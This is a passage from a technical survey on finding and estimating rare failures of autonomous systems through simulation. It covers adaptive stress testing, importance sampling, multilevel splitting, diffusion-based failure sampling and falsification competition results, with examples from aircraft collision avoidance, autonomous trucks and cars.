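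Many of the two-aircraft cases depended on timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had told one pilot to climb but before that pilot responded. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft. In the three-aircraft tests, the search found cases where all the aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and then the same instruction, so they drew closer without separating vertically. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem and was working on it.

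Direct Monte Carlo simulation, which draws disturbances from the probability model without steering them, found no near-collisions in the same two-aircraft setup and the same computing time.

A variant of AST runs two systems side by side and rewards failures that occur in only one of them. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. They found 28 runs in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 in which only TCAS did. Several of these runs came from the same encounter, so it is better to compare the number of separate encounters, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. ACAS X also did better in ordinary simulations of large sets of encounters, with 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS. The AST results contributed to the safety case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in 2018.

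### From one failure to all of them

The likeliest single sequence can mislead about which kind of failure is likeliest. Suppose the false signal causes a collision only at one particular step, but speed-ups at any three of the ten steps also cause one. There are 120 ways to place three speed-ups, so their total probability is about 0.0001. A false-signal collision is then only about 8 times as likely as a speed-up collision, even though it is about 950 times as likely as any single speed-up sequence.

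A developer may want a sample from the whole distribution over failures. This is the original distribution of disturbances with every safe run removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. It is also the ideal proposal distribution for estimating the failure probability.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can draw such a sample even when the failure probability is unknown. In its simplest form, it starts from a failing sequence x and proposes a small random change, x′. If x′ is safe, the chain stays at x. If x′ also fails, the chain moves there with probability p(x′)/p(x), or always if that ratio is above 1. Over a long run, the chain visits each failure in proportion to its probability.

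When failures are rare, most proposals are safe and the chain hardly moves. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) deals with this by replacing the sharp boundary between safe and failing runs with a smooth curve, so near misses keep some probability.

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) uses a similar idea. It lowers the log-probability of a safe run by Δ²/(2ε), where Δ is the run's distance from failure and ε sets how sharp the boundary between safe and failing runs is. For a run that misses failure by 1 metre, the log-probability falls by 5 when ε is 0.1 and by 50 when ε is 0.01. This penalty gives the log-probability a slope towards failure, which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC, uses to take long steps towards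 likely failures. Computing the slope requires a differentiable simulator, so the method does not work on a black box. The method also starts many chains from different points, because a single chain can get stuck in one group of failures.

Sampling failures by likelihood was tested on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing, with disturbances to the pedestrian's acceleration and the car's sensors. Of 20,000 samples, 78% were collisions, compared with 0.05% for direct Monte Carlo. Neighbouring samples in a chain resemble each other, so the 15,600 collisions amount to far fewer independent discoveries. In the likelier collisions, the pedestrian walked almost normally and sensor errors misled the car. In some extreme ones, the car had stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. Sampling by likelihood makes such cases rarer, but someone still has to decide whether they count as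 failures of the car.

*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) also treats failure prediction as sampling, but looks for failures that are both likely and severe, and suggests low-cost repairs.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) presents DiFS, a method for testing black-box systems. DiFS trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Training gradually adds random noise to real examples, and the network learns to reverse each step. It can then turn pure noise into new examples, which here are disturbance sequences. The network also takes a robustness value as input, so a tester can request a sequence that brings the system a given distance from failure.

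At first there are few or no failures to learn from, so DiFS works towards them in rounds:

1. Draw disturbance sequences from p(x), simulate them and train the network on the results.
2. Set a threshold at a low quantile of the robustness values, such as the median.
3. Pick target values evenly between the failure level and the threshold, have the network generate a sequence for each, and simulate them.
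4. Compute a new threshold from this batch, and add the batch to the stored data.
5. Retrain the network on all stored sequences at or below the old threshold, then return to step 3 with the new one. Stop when the threshold reaches the failure level.

Suppose robustness is the smallest gap between two cars, and half the first batch has gaps below 12 metres. DiFS then generates a batch with target gaps between 0 and 12 metres. If half of that batch has gaps below 7 metres, DiFS retrains on every run with a gap of up to 12 metres and changes the target to between 0 and 7 metres. With the median as the threshold, the loop ends once at least half of a batch fails.

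After the first batch, the loop no longer uses p(x) directly, so it has no step to correct the proportions if the network starts producing too many failures of one kind. The match with the true distribution therefore has to be checked by experiment.

To do this, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 true failures per problem through direct Monte Carlo simulation. They drew a neighbourhood around each true failure, extending to the fifth-nearest other true failure. Density, which measures fidelity, is the average number of neighbourhoods that a generated sample falls into, divided by five. It is low if the samples lie far from true failures, and it can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated sample, so it is low if the method misses whole groups of failures.

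The table gives the results for the two hardest problems tested. In one, a lunar lander has to touch down on a pad despite errors in its measured position and angle. In the other, an automatic system has to stop an F-16 from hitting the ground despite errors in its measured orientation and rotation. The cross-entropy method used a mixture of two normal distributions.

| Problem | Method | Density | Coverage | Samples that fail |
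|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | DiFS | 0.65 | 0.88 | 67% |
| Lander | Cross-entropy | none | none | 0% |
| Lander | AST | 0.11 | 0.03 | 91% |
| F-16 | DiFS | 0.89 | 0.98 | 69% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 0.74 | 0.34 | 42% |
| F-16 | AST | 0.16 | 0.002 | 41% |

The lander fails about once in 1.8 million runs, and collecting its true failures took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. DiFS had a budget of 100,000 simulations, in which direct Monte Carlo would probably have found no failures. AST's coverage was low, as expected, because it searches for a single failure.

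A later method, DiffTilt, generates the environment and the resulting run together. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues argue in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) that searching for rare inputs and rare behaviours separately multiplies the difficulty.

### A commercial truck

Most of these tests used simple controllers. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied AST and DiFS to a commercial autonomous trucking system whose planner follows a hierarchy of rules and has safety overrides. The research team included staff from Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that also supported the work.

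In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. The only disturbance is an error in where the truck perceives that vehicle to be. At each step, the error comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviations in metres of

```
along the road:     0.02 x + 1
across the road:    0.00625 y + 0.2
```

where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle in each direction. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, the standard deviations are 2 metres along the road and 0.225 metres across it. A failure is a collision between the truck and the other vehicle.

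Warner and colleagues changed AST's reward so that a run ending in a collision gets a final reward of zero, while a run without one gets a fixed penalty plus a further penalty proportional to the miss distance. DiFS started with 500 random runs, trained on them, generated another 500 and trained again. Its threshold separated the lowest 30% of robustness values from the rest. The table shows what each method found.

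| Method | Training runs | Collisions in training | Evaluation runs | Collisions in evaluation | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | none | none | 2,000 | 0 | 26.2 |
| AST | 1,000 | 877 | 300 | 284 | 14.5 |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 24 | 300 | 9 | 16.8 |

Direct Monte Carlo had a fair chance, with more runs and more time than either of the other methods had for training and evaluation combined. However, 2,000 runs without a collision only put an upper bound of about 0.15% on the failure probability, with 95% confidence, so a somewhat longer test might have found a collision. The table also leaves out 4,500 earlier runs that tested 15 combinations of AST settings, with 300 runs each. For comparison, a simple car-following rule called the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of Monte Carlo runs.

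DiFS produced failures far less often here than on the lander or the F-16. Under its original stopping rule, training would have continued until 30% of a batch crashed, so two rounds were probably too few. Still, nine collisions in 300 runs is far more than one would expect from direct Monte Carlo.

AST found many more collisions than DiFS, but they were less likely. Their average log-probability was −2,870, against −1,491 for DiFS. Each log-probability is summed only up to the moment of impact, so collisions at different times are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. The preliminary tests show the same trade-off as the failure bonus in the T-junction example. Lowering the fixed penalty from 10,000 to 1,000 raised the average log-probability from −5,360 to −2,124 but reduced the collision rate from 96% to 72%.

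Warner and colleagues classify four of the nine DiFS collisions as unavoidable, because preventing them would have required braking harder than the truck's limit of 7 metres per second squared. They attribute the other five to the planner. But the required braking first exceeded that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so earlier braking might have prevented some of the four.

### Patterns in the noise

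A reader can't tell from a list of several hundred position errors why the truck crashed, so Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to look for shared patterns in 300 collisions from the trained AST policy. PCA finds the pattern along which a set of sequences varies most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Adding the right amount of each pattern to the average sequence approximately reproduces any sequence in the set.

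The researchers grouped the patterns into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a sequence of position errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". These sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested. The largest values in the patterns tended to come just before impact, indicating that the truck was most vulnerable then. The trained AST policy also caused a collision in every run when the cut-in distance was 5 metres longer or shorter. The planner's weakness therefore extends beyond one exact scenario, although all the tests were similar cut-ins.

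The eigenfailures also showed that AST's search had missed the likeliest failure. The collision required an error to the left, but AST first added an unnecessary error to the right. Under this noise model, zero error is always more likely than any other error, so the same failure without the error to the right would have been more likely.

Warner and colleagues infer that errors along the road influence the outcome more than errors across it, but this is doubtful. Their evidence is that errors along the road varied more between collisions, and the first three patterns explained only 40% of this variation. However, the noise model makes these errors several times larger to begin with. High variation could also mean that many different values lead to the same crash, while the consistent errors across the road cause it. Rerunning the collisions with only one type of error would settle the question.

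### What the noise model decides

Every ranking by likelihood depends on the assumed probabilities, and these are often guesses. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer had no driving data for their T-junction model, so they made larger disturbances rarer. In the aircraft study, some near-collisions followed a sudden, aggressive manoeuvre. Lee and colleagues judged such cases even rarer in reality than in their model, which left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful.

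Treating time steps as independent can also reverse the ranking of two failures. In the T-junction example, this assumption gives three speed-ups a probability of 0.01³, not counting the normal steps. But a driver who starts to speed up usually continues for more than a fifth of a second. If each speed-up always lasted three steps, the speed-up collision would have a probability of about 0.008 and be ten times as likely as the false-signal collision.

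Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as the most error that a safety specification would allow, rather than as a measurement of a real sensor. They argue that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they stay in one direction. Under the model, 50 errors of one standard deviation, all to the left, have the same probability density as any particular sequence of 50 errors of that size in mixed directions. But random draws would put all 50 on the left only about once in 10¹⁵ runs. A slightly misaligned camera could err to the left 50 times in a row on every drive, with errors small enough to meet the specification.

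## Estimating how often the system fails

Once a tester chooses a distribution of scenarios, the failure probability p is fixed. Plain Monte Carlo simulation estimates p by drawing n scenarios from that distribution, running them and taking the share that fail.

Give each test a score of 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. A single score has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p), so the average of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that variance, divided by p, is the typical error as a fraction of the true value:

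```
relative error = √( p(1 − p)/n ) / p = √( (1 − p)/(np) )
```

When p is small, the relative error is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 96 failures comes from the same formula. It gives a relative error of 1/√96, or about 10%, so about 95% of estimates fall within 20% of the true value.

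For example, a system might have one disturbance, x, which follows a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). If the system fails whenever x is above 4, the probability of failure, p, is about 0.0000317. Estimating p with a 10% error needs about 3.2 million tests. At thirty seconds each, they would take one computer three years, and all but about 100 would pass.

### Importance sampling

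Importance sampling draws the tests from a different distribution, the proposal q(x), under which failures are common. It then gives each failure a weight of w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the original probability density. If the proposal produces some scenario ten times too often, each occurrence counts for a tenth. The estimate is the average weighted score:

```
estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · fail(xᵢ)
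```

Here fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The weights remove the bias because q(x) cancels when one takes the average over the proposal:

```
∫ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · fail(x) dx = ∫ p(x) · fail(x) dx = p
```

The only condition is that q(x) must be above zero for every failure that can occur.

In the example, the proposal can be a normal distribution centred at 4 instead of 0. Half the tests then fail, and the weight is exp(8 − 4x). A failure at x = 4 counts for 0.000335, and one at x = 5 for 0.0000061. The average squared score is e¹⁶ times the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, or about 5.5p². Subtracting p² gives a variance of 4.5p² per test, so the relative error is √(4.5/n). An error of 10% takes about 450 tests, roughly one seven-thousandth of the number that plain sampling needs.

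The ideal proposal q(x) would be the distribution of failures, which equals p(x)/p for failing scenarios and zero elsewhere. Every weight would then equal p, so a single test would give the exact failure probability. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing p and where the failures are, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### A confident underestimate

Now suppose the system also fails when x is below −4. The true failure probability doubles to 0.0000633, but the tester doesn't know about the second region and keeps the proposal centred at 4. The estimate is still unbiased, because a test below −4 would have a weight of more than 26 billion, enough to make up the missing half on average. But the proposal produces such a test only about six times in 10¹⁶, so the tester will almost certainly never see one. After 450 tests, the tester reports a failure probability of about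 0.0000317, half the true value, with an error of 10%, and cannot tell from the results that the figure is too low.

This also happens with learned proposals. In work on state-dependent proposals, Delecki and colleagues tested an inverted pendulum that random pushes can topple to the left or the right. A cross-entropy method, which learned one distribution of pushes for every moment, sampled only one of the two directions. Over ten trials of 50,000 simulations, its estimates were on average 54% too low, with a spread of only 5 percentage points. Plain Monte Carlo was on average 39% too low, but its spread was 99 points, so the tester could at least see that its estimates were unreliable.

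### Learning a proposal

To estimate probabilities, the cross-entropy method from the search section must also apply each test's importance weight when it refits its proposal distribution to the most dangerous tests. This moves the distribution towards likely failures as well as severe ones.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to an ego vehicle and five other cars on a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove the other cars. The proposal distribution could vary the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, along with 404 weights in the driving network. Under the learned distribution, the other cars boxed in the ego vehicle, and those behind it drove 20% faster. A test counted as dangerous if the time to collision,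 calculated from the current speeds, fell below a threshold.

The table shows the estimates for a laser-guided ego vehicle at the strictest threshold, 0.14 seconds.

| Method | Tests in the estimate | Dangerous events per million runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

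For the same number of tests, cross-entropy has the smaller error, but the table leaves out the 500,000 simulations it used to learn its proposal. Plain Monte Carlo with all 600,000 simulations would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million, half that of cross-entropy. For a second ego vehicle, which drove by camera, learning took only 20,000 simulations. With 50,000 further tests and a threshold of 0.22 seconds, cross-entropy had a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 for plain Monte Carlo. At 0.25 seconds, where dangerous events were more common, cross-entropy had the larger error. The paper's headline figure, that cross-entropy finds 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, therefore does not mean that it needs 2 to 20 times fewer simulations.

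Importance sampling also becomes harder as the number of random quantities grows, because each test's weight is a product of one factor per quantity. Suppose a run has 100 independent normal disturbances and the proposal shifts the mean of each by 0.3 standard deviations. Each shift is small, but the weights have a variance of e⁹ − 1, or about 8,100, around their average of 1. A few very large weights then dominate the estimate, and most tests contribute almost nothing to it.

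State-dependent proposals reduce this problem by changing the disturbances only where doing so helps. In the method of Delecki and colleagues, a neural network takes the current state of the simulation as input and outputs a normal distribution for the next disturbance. For the pendulum, it learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, so one proposal covered both directions. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each step. The table gives the average size of the error, as a percentage of the true value, after 50,000 simulations. This total includes the simulations used for learning, because the final estimate reuses all the tests.

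| Problem | Failures per million runs | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car and pedestrian at a crossing | 59 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 22 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 66 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

By the plain Monte Carlo formula, matching the last column would take roughly 0.9 million to 9 million simulations, or 18 to 180 times as many. The upper figure is shaky because the "true" values came from 10 million plain simulations, which contained only about 200 pendulum failures, so the reference value is itself uncertain by 7%.

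### Reaching failure in stages

Multilevel splitting, which structural engineers know as subset simulation, doesn't need anyone to design a proposal. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A car cannot come within 0 metres of a pedestrian without first coming within 5 metres, then 2. The failure probability is the chance of passing the first level, times the chance of passing the second given the first, and so on:

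1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the original distribution and simulate them.
2. Set a level that the most dangerous tenth of the batch passes, and discard the rest.
3. Refill the batch by copying the survivors and changing each copy at random with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which keeps only changes that stay beyond the level.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the next level would lie beyond the failure threshold. Use the threshold itself as the last level, and multiply all the shares together.

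In the one-disturbance example, with failures above 4 only, the levels would be close to these:

| Level | Share of the batch that passes |
|---|---|
| x above 1.28 | 0.1 |
| x above 2.33 | 0.1 |
| x above 3.09 | 0.1 |
| x above 3.72 | 0.1 |
| x above 4 | 0.317 |

The product is 0.0000317. If the tests in each batch were independent, estimating it with a relative error of 10% would take about 3,800 tests per level, or 19,000 in all. The real number is higher because the altered copies resemble the scenarios they came from. For comparison, a well-placed proposal needs 450 tests and plain Monte Carlo needs 3.2 million. The advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows as failures become rarer, because making a failure ten times rarer adds one level to the chain but multiplies the number of plain Monte Carlo tests by ten.

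Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used splitting to test OpenPilot, a highway driver-assistance system from Comma AI, in the CARLA simulator. They estimated one failure in 1,250 miles and report needing about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would. OpenPilot had by then driven more than 10 million miles on public roads, which would imply about 8,000 failures at that rate, yet the paper mentions a lack of publicly discussed incidents. The simulated failure rate is not directly comparable with the road record, because a human driver supervises OpenPilot on the road and can take over.

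Splitting can still lose a failure region. If all the survivors of an early level happen to lie on one side, later batches consist of their descendants, and small random changes may never carry a copy across to the other side. Versions that replace MCMC with a single moving proposal have the same weakness. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, illustrate subset simulation with a problem in two normal variables, which fails when

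```
5 − x₂ − 0.7(x₁ − 0.1)² ≤ 0
```

Most of the failure probability lies in two groups, one with x₁ near −2.4 and one with x₁ near 2.6. The most likely failure in the right group has about 60% of the probability density of the most likely failure in the left group. A proposal that always moves to the best point found so far would tend to settle on the left and miss much of the failure probability. Helal and Elvira's method moves several proposals through the levels at once, weights each test by the average density of all the proposals, and reuses the tests from every stage in the final estimate. On benchmarks from structural reliability rather than driving, they report more accurate estimates from fewer samples than competing methods.

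The levels also need a score that measures progress towards failure, and an obvious score can leave out relevant information. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that fail only if parts break in a particular order. In one small example, a backup power supply has to fail twice, both times almost as early as it can, while the mains supply has to last almost as long as it can. The number of broken parts doesn't show whether a run is on course for this. The paper's method searches backwards from the failed states to find which combinations of timings can still lead there, and uses the number of remaining steps as the score.

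A follow-up by Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, also redraws the remaining times during a run and stops runs that can no longer fail before the deadline. These changes made the estimates substantially more accurate on models of component failures and a queueing network. But the backward search needs an explicit model of the system, so it would not work on a car the tester can only run as a black box.

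### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting discards a scenario that falls just short of the level and keeps one just past it. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) replace these hard levels with a gradual penalty in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. At each stage they multiply the density of a passing scenario by exp(−βm), where m is the margin by which it passes, and leave failures unchanged. β starts at zero and rises from stage to stage. A scenario that passes by 2 metres keeps 82% of its density when β is 0.1, 14% when β is 1 and almost none when β is 5.

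Each penalty leaves only a fraction of the previous total probability. The failure probability is the product of these fractions and the share of the last batch that fails. The method estimates each fraction by comparing samples from two neighbouring stages through a "bridge" distribution halfway between them. This comparison is accurate only if the two stages overlap, so a normalising flow, a neural network whose calculation can run in reverse, first reshapes both into something close to a standard normal distribution. Because the penalty is smooth, the method can also follow the slope of the score towards failure.

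Sinha and colleagues allowed each method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows their results as typical errors, in percent of the true failure probability. For the racing systems, the errors include only the variation between trials, because the true values were too uncertain to compare against.

| System | Failures per million runs | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
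|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusts, design 1 | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing in gusts, design 2 | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing car, AttentionAgentRacer | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Plain Monte Carlo would have needed about 110 times as many simulations to match neural bridge sampling on the first rocket, 11 times as many on the second, and 5 to 8 times as many on the racing cars. For the car in the valley, it would have needed less than 3 times as many, and splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo. The car's failures form a thin, sharply curved region, and random changes easily move outside it. The car's controller came with a formal proof that it reaches its target, but the proof assumed a starting speed of exactly zero. The failures appeared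 when Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random speed.

The racing results are a good argument for estimating how often rare failures happen. The two driving systems had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one failed more than twice as often as the other.

The comparison favours neural bridge sampling by counting a simulation that also returns the slope of the score as a single simulation, although computing the slope takes extra work. Many driving simulators can't supply a slope. For the racing cars, Sinha and colleagues had to estimate the slope with a Gaussian process surrogate, which may be one reason the gain was smaller there.

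### Bayesian safety validation

Splitting and neural bridge sampling both need a graded score. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use only pass or fail. They fit a Gaussian process to the results so far, which predicts a failure probability for every point in the scenario space. Each round then adds three tests:

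- One where the prediction is most uncertain.
- One on the predicted boundary between passing and failing.
- One drawn at random from the predicted failures, with likelier scenarios more probable.

The first two choices favour likely scenarios early and spread over the whole space later. When the budget runs out, the surrogate labels each point of a fine grid as pass or fail. The estimated failure probability is the share of the total likelihood that falls on failing points.

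The main experiment tested the neural network that an autonomous cargo aircraft from the company Xwing uses to find the runway in camera images. The X-Plane simulator generated images for different approach angles, usually near 3 degrees, and distances of up to 4 nautical miles. A test failed if the network missed the runway in the image. Of 999 tests, 571 failed. The method estimated the failure probability at 0.0058, and this estimate had settled after just over 400 tests. Plain Monte Carlo would have found about six failures in 999 tests, and it would need about 17,000 tests for a 10% error.

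A settled estimate can still be wrong, and nobody knows the detector's true failure probability. The evidence for accuracy comes from three artificial problems with known answers, where the error was below 1% after 999 tests. With the same surrogate but uniformly random tests, it was 5% to 26%. In a separate trial with only 90 tests, Moss and colleagues switched off parts of the method on a problem with two separate failure regions:

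| Tests chosen by | Share of tests that failed | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

A method that finds many failures can still estimate their probability poorly. The boundary rule concentrated on one failure region and badly misestimated the total failure probability. Exploration alone found few failures but estimated their probability almost as well as the full method.

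Importance weights do not protect this estimate as they do the earlier ones, because they correct for where the grid points lie but not for a surrogate that labels a failing region as safe. The grid also limits the method to a few parameters. The 500 by 500 grid for two parameters has 250,000 points, and an equally fine grid for six would have about 16 quadrillion. For systems whose results vary between identical runs, Moss and colleagues weight the actual test results instead of using a grid. They write that the method supplements the aircraft's usual certification process with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

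### What a tester can guarantee

Like the 3/n bound, a standard confidence interval for a percentage is not valid for tests that a search has chosen. For the runway detector's 571 failures in 999 tests, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 54% to 60%, about a hundred times the estimated failure probability. Importance weights correct the average but not the interval, because the formula assumes that every score is 0 or 1, and weighted scores are not. An interval based on the observed spread of the weighted scores can be wrong too, as it was for the tester who missed the failures below −4.

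*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* derives an upper bound that does hold for weighted tests. It begins with a "defensive" proposal, which draws a share α of the tests from the suspected failure region and the rest from the original distribution. The proposal density is then at least (1 − α) times the original density everywhere, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With half the tests from each source, the largest possible weight is 2, and a single surprise can no longer be worth 26 billion. With probability at least 1 − β,

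```
p ≤ Z + √( 2V ln(2/β) / N ) + 7W ln(2/β) / ( 3(N − 1) )
```

where Z is the average weighted score, V is the sample variance of the scores and N is the number of tests. (The theorem as printed extends the square root over the last term, but the proof gives this version.) The bound holds for any finite N and makes no assumption about the shape of the failure region. It does require the tester to be able to compute both densities, and to draw the N tests independently from a proposal that stays fixed. The software therefore has to learn the suspected region in an earlier stage with separate tests.

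In the paper's driving experiment, a car must brake to avoid the one ahead. The starting states were safe under a simplified model with strong brakes, but the tests used weaker brakes, and about 0.845% of the states led to a collision. The gap between the new bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the ordinary bound from plain tests. The gain on a simulated quadrotor was small. After a million tests, the new bound was 0.0138 and the ordinary one was 0.0143, while the true value was about 0.0137.

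Neither of those failure probabilities is very small, and the last term of the formula matters more when failures are rare. In the one-disturbance example with half the tests from each source, that term alone is 0.038 after 450 tests at 95% confidence, more than a thousand times the failure probability. Reducing it to 0.00001 takes about 1.7 million tests. The whole bound is then about 0.000042, while the same number of plain tests would typically give a bound of 0.000039. A good proposal therefore greatly reduces the number of tests needed for the estimate but does little to reduce the number needed for the guarantee, at least until the number of tests runs into the millions. I think this is hard to avoid without further assumptions, because a second failure region might lie anywhere and only the tests from the original distribution protect against it.

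### Bounding the failing volume

Part-X gets more out of each test by assuming something about the scenarios between tests. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, start with the whole scenario space as one box and proceed as follows:

1. Run some tests in each undecided box, choosing part of them by Bayesian optimisation to look for low robustness.
2. Fit a separate Gaussian process to the robustness values in each box.
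3. Label the box "satisfying" if even the lowest plausible robustness in it (the prediction minus about twice its uncertainty) is above zero, and "violating" if even the highest is below zero.
4. Cut every undecided box into equal parts along a randomly chosen dimension, and return to step 1.

The method continues to run some tests in labelled boxes, mostly where the model still predicts a noticeable chance of failure. A box can lose its label if the new results contradict it. The process stops when the budget runs out or every undecided box is too small to cut.

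The result is a map of the space as well as an estimate of how much of it fails. In the simplified cut-in example, where 2.1% of the space fails, the boxes might end up as 1.5% violating, 1% undecided and 97.5% satisfying. If every label is right, the failing share lies between 1.5% and 2.5%. The volume that Part-X reports counts only the violating boxes, so a careful tester would also report the undecided share. Pedrielli and colleagues also derive bounds on how much of the volume is mislabeled. Part-X can process tests that another tool has already run, without running more, which gives a developer some idea of what an unsuccessful search ruled out.

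These conclusions depend on the Gaussian processes' uncertainty estimates being accurate. Part-X assumes that the system always responds to the same scenario in the same way, and that robustness is continuous within local regions but may jump between them. Because it fits a separate model to each region, it can handle an emergency brake that switches off at some boundary, provided that some tests fall on each side. If a box contains a narrow pocket of failures but every test in it passed by a wide margin, the model predicts that the pocket passes by a wide margin too, and Part-X labels the whole box satisfying. The bound for weighted tests allows for such a pocket, which is why it needs so many more tests.

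The failing volume equals the failure probability only if all scenarios are equally likely. A tester with a believable distribution of scenarios could correct for this by weighting each box by its probability instead of its size.

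## How guided search compares with random testing

A guided search takes work to set up and relies on assumptions about the score, so it has to do better than uniform random testing to be worth using. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that check models of physical systems, publishes results for uniform random testing alongside those of the tools competing in its falsification category.

### The 2026 competition

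Khandait and colleagues report that eight tools took part in 2026. The models include the automatic gearbox (AT), the line of five cars (CC), a fuel controller (AFC), a neural network that positions a magnet (NN), a pacemaker (PM) and a steam condenser (SC). Each team ran its tool on its own computers ten times per requirement, usually with a limit of 1,500 simulations per run, and submitted the inputs it found. An independent program checked whether each input was within the allowed range and violated the requirement. The program does not yet work for every model, so some results remain unconfirmed.

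The competition has two input formats. In the free format, each team chooses its own control points and how to fill in the values between them. In the fixed format, the rules divide the input into blocks of constant value. For example, the gearbox's throttle and brake can change at most once every five seconds.

Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, introduced five synthetic models because the field had too few benchmarks. Without them, the fixed format has 24 requirements. Random testing found a counterexample in all ten runs for 15 of these requirements, in some runs for four and in no run for five. A perfect success rate on any of those 15 is therefore no evidence that a tool's guidance helps.

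The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those runs in brackets.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (car speed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) |
| AT2 (engine speed) | 10 (19) | 10 (22) | 10 (83) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) |
| AT6b (car speed while the engine is slow) | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) |
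| CC2 (gap must keep reaching 15) | 10 (12) | 10 (11) | 10 (84) | 10 (4) | 0 |
| CC4 (gap must keep returning to 8) | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | 8 (523) |
| CCx (all gaps between the five cars) | 6 (397) | 8 (231) | 3 (47) | 10 (40) | 10 (102) |

Guidance clearly helps on AT1, where random testing made up to 15,000 attempts without success. But on AT6b, random testing succeeded in all ten runs and ARIsTEO in only four. With so few runs, a difference between 10 successes and 8 could easily be chance, but a difference between 10 and 4 probably isn't. ARIsTEO searches a linear surrogate, and a gearbox that changes gear is far from linear, so the search probably kept producing inputs that did not violate the requirement on the real model.

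ATheNA often did worse than random testing, even though its engineers wrote part of its score by hand after studying each model. On the 15 requirements for which random testing found a violation in every run, ATheNA needed more simulations on nine and fewer on five, and on AT6b it failed to find a violation in one run. ATheNA uses simulated annealing, which searches in a series of small steps. When failures are common, independent draws from the whole space can find one sooner.

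CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, provides the strongest evidence for guided search. It was tested on 16 of the 24 requirements with a limit of only 100 simulations per run, and it succeeded in at least eight runs out of ten on each. On 13 of the 16, it succeeded more often than random testing or needed fewer simulations, although some of the differences were small. At the rate measured for AT6b, random testing would succeed within 100 simulations only about 19% of the time.

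### The share of the space that fails

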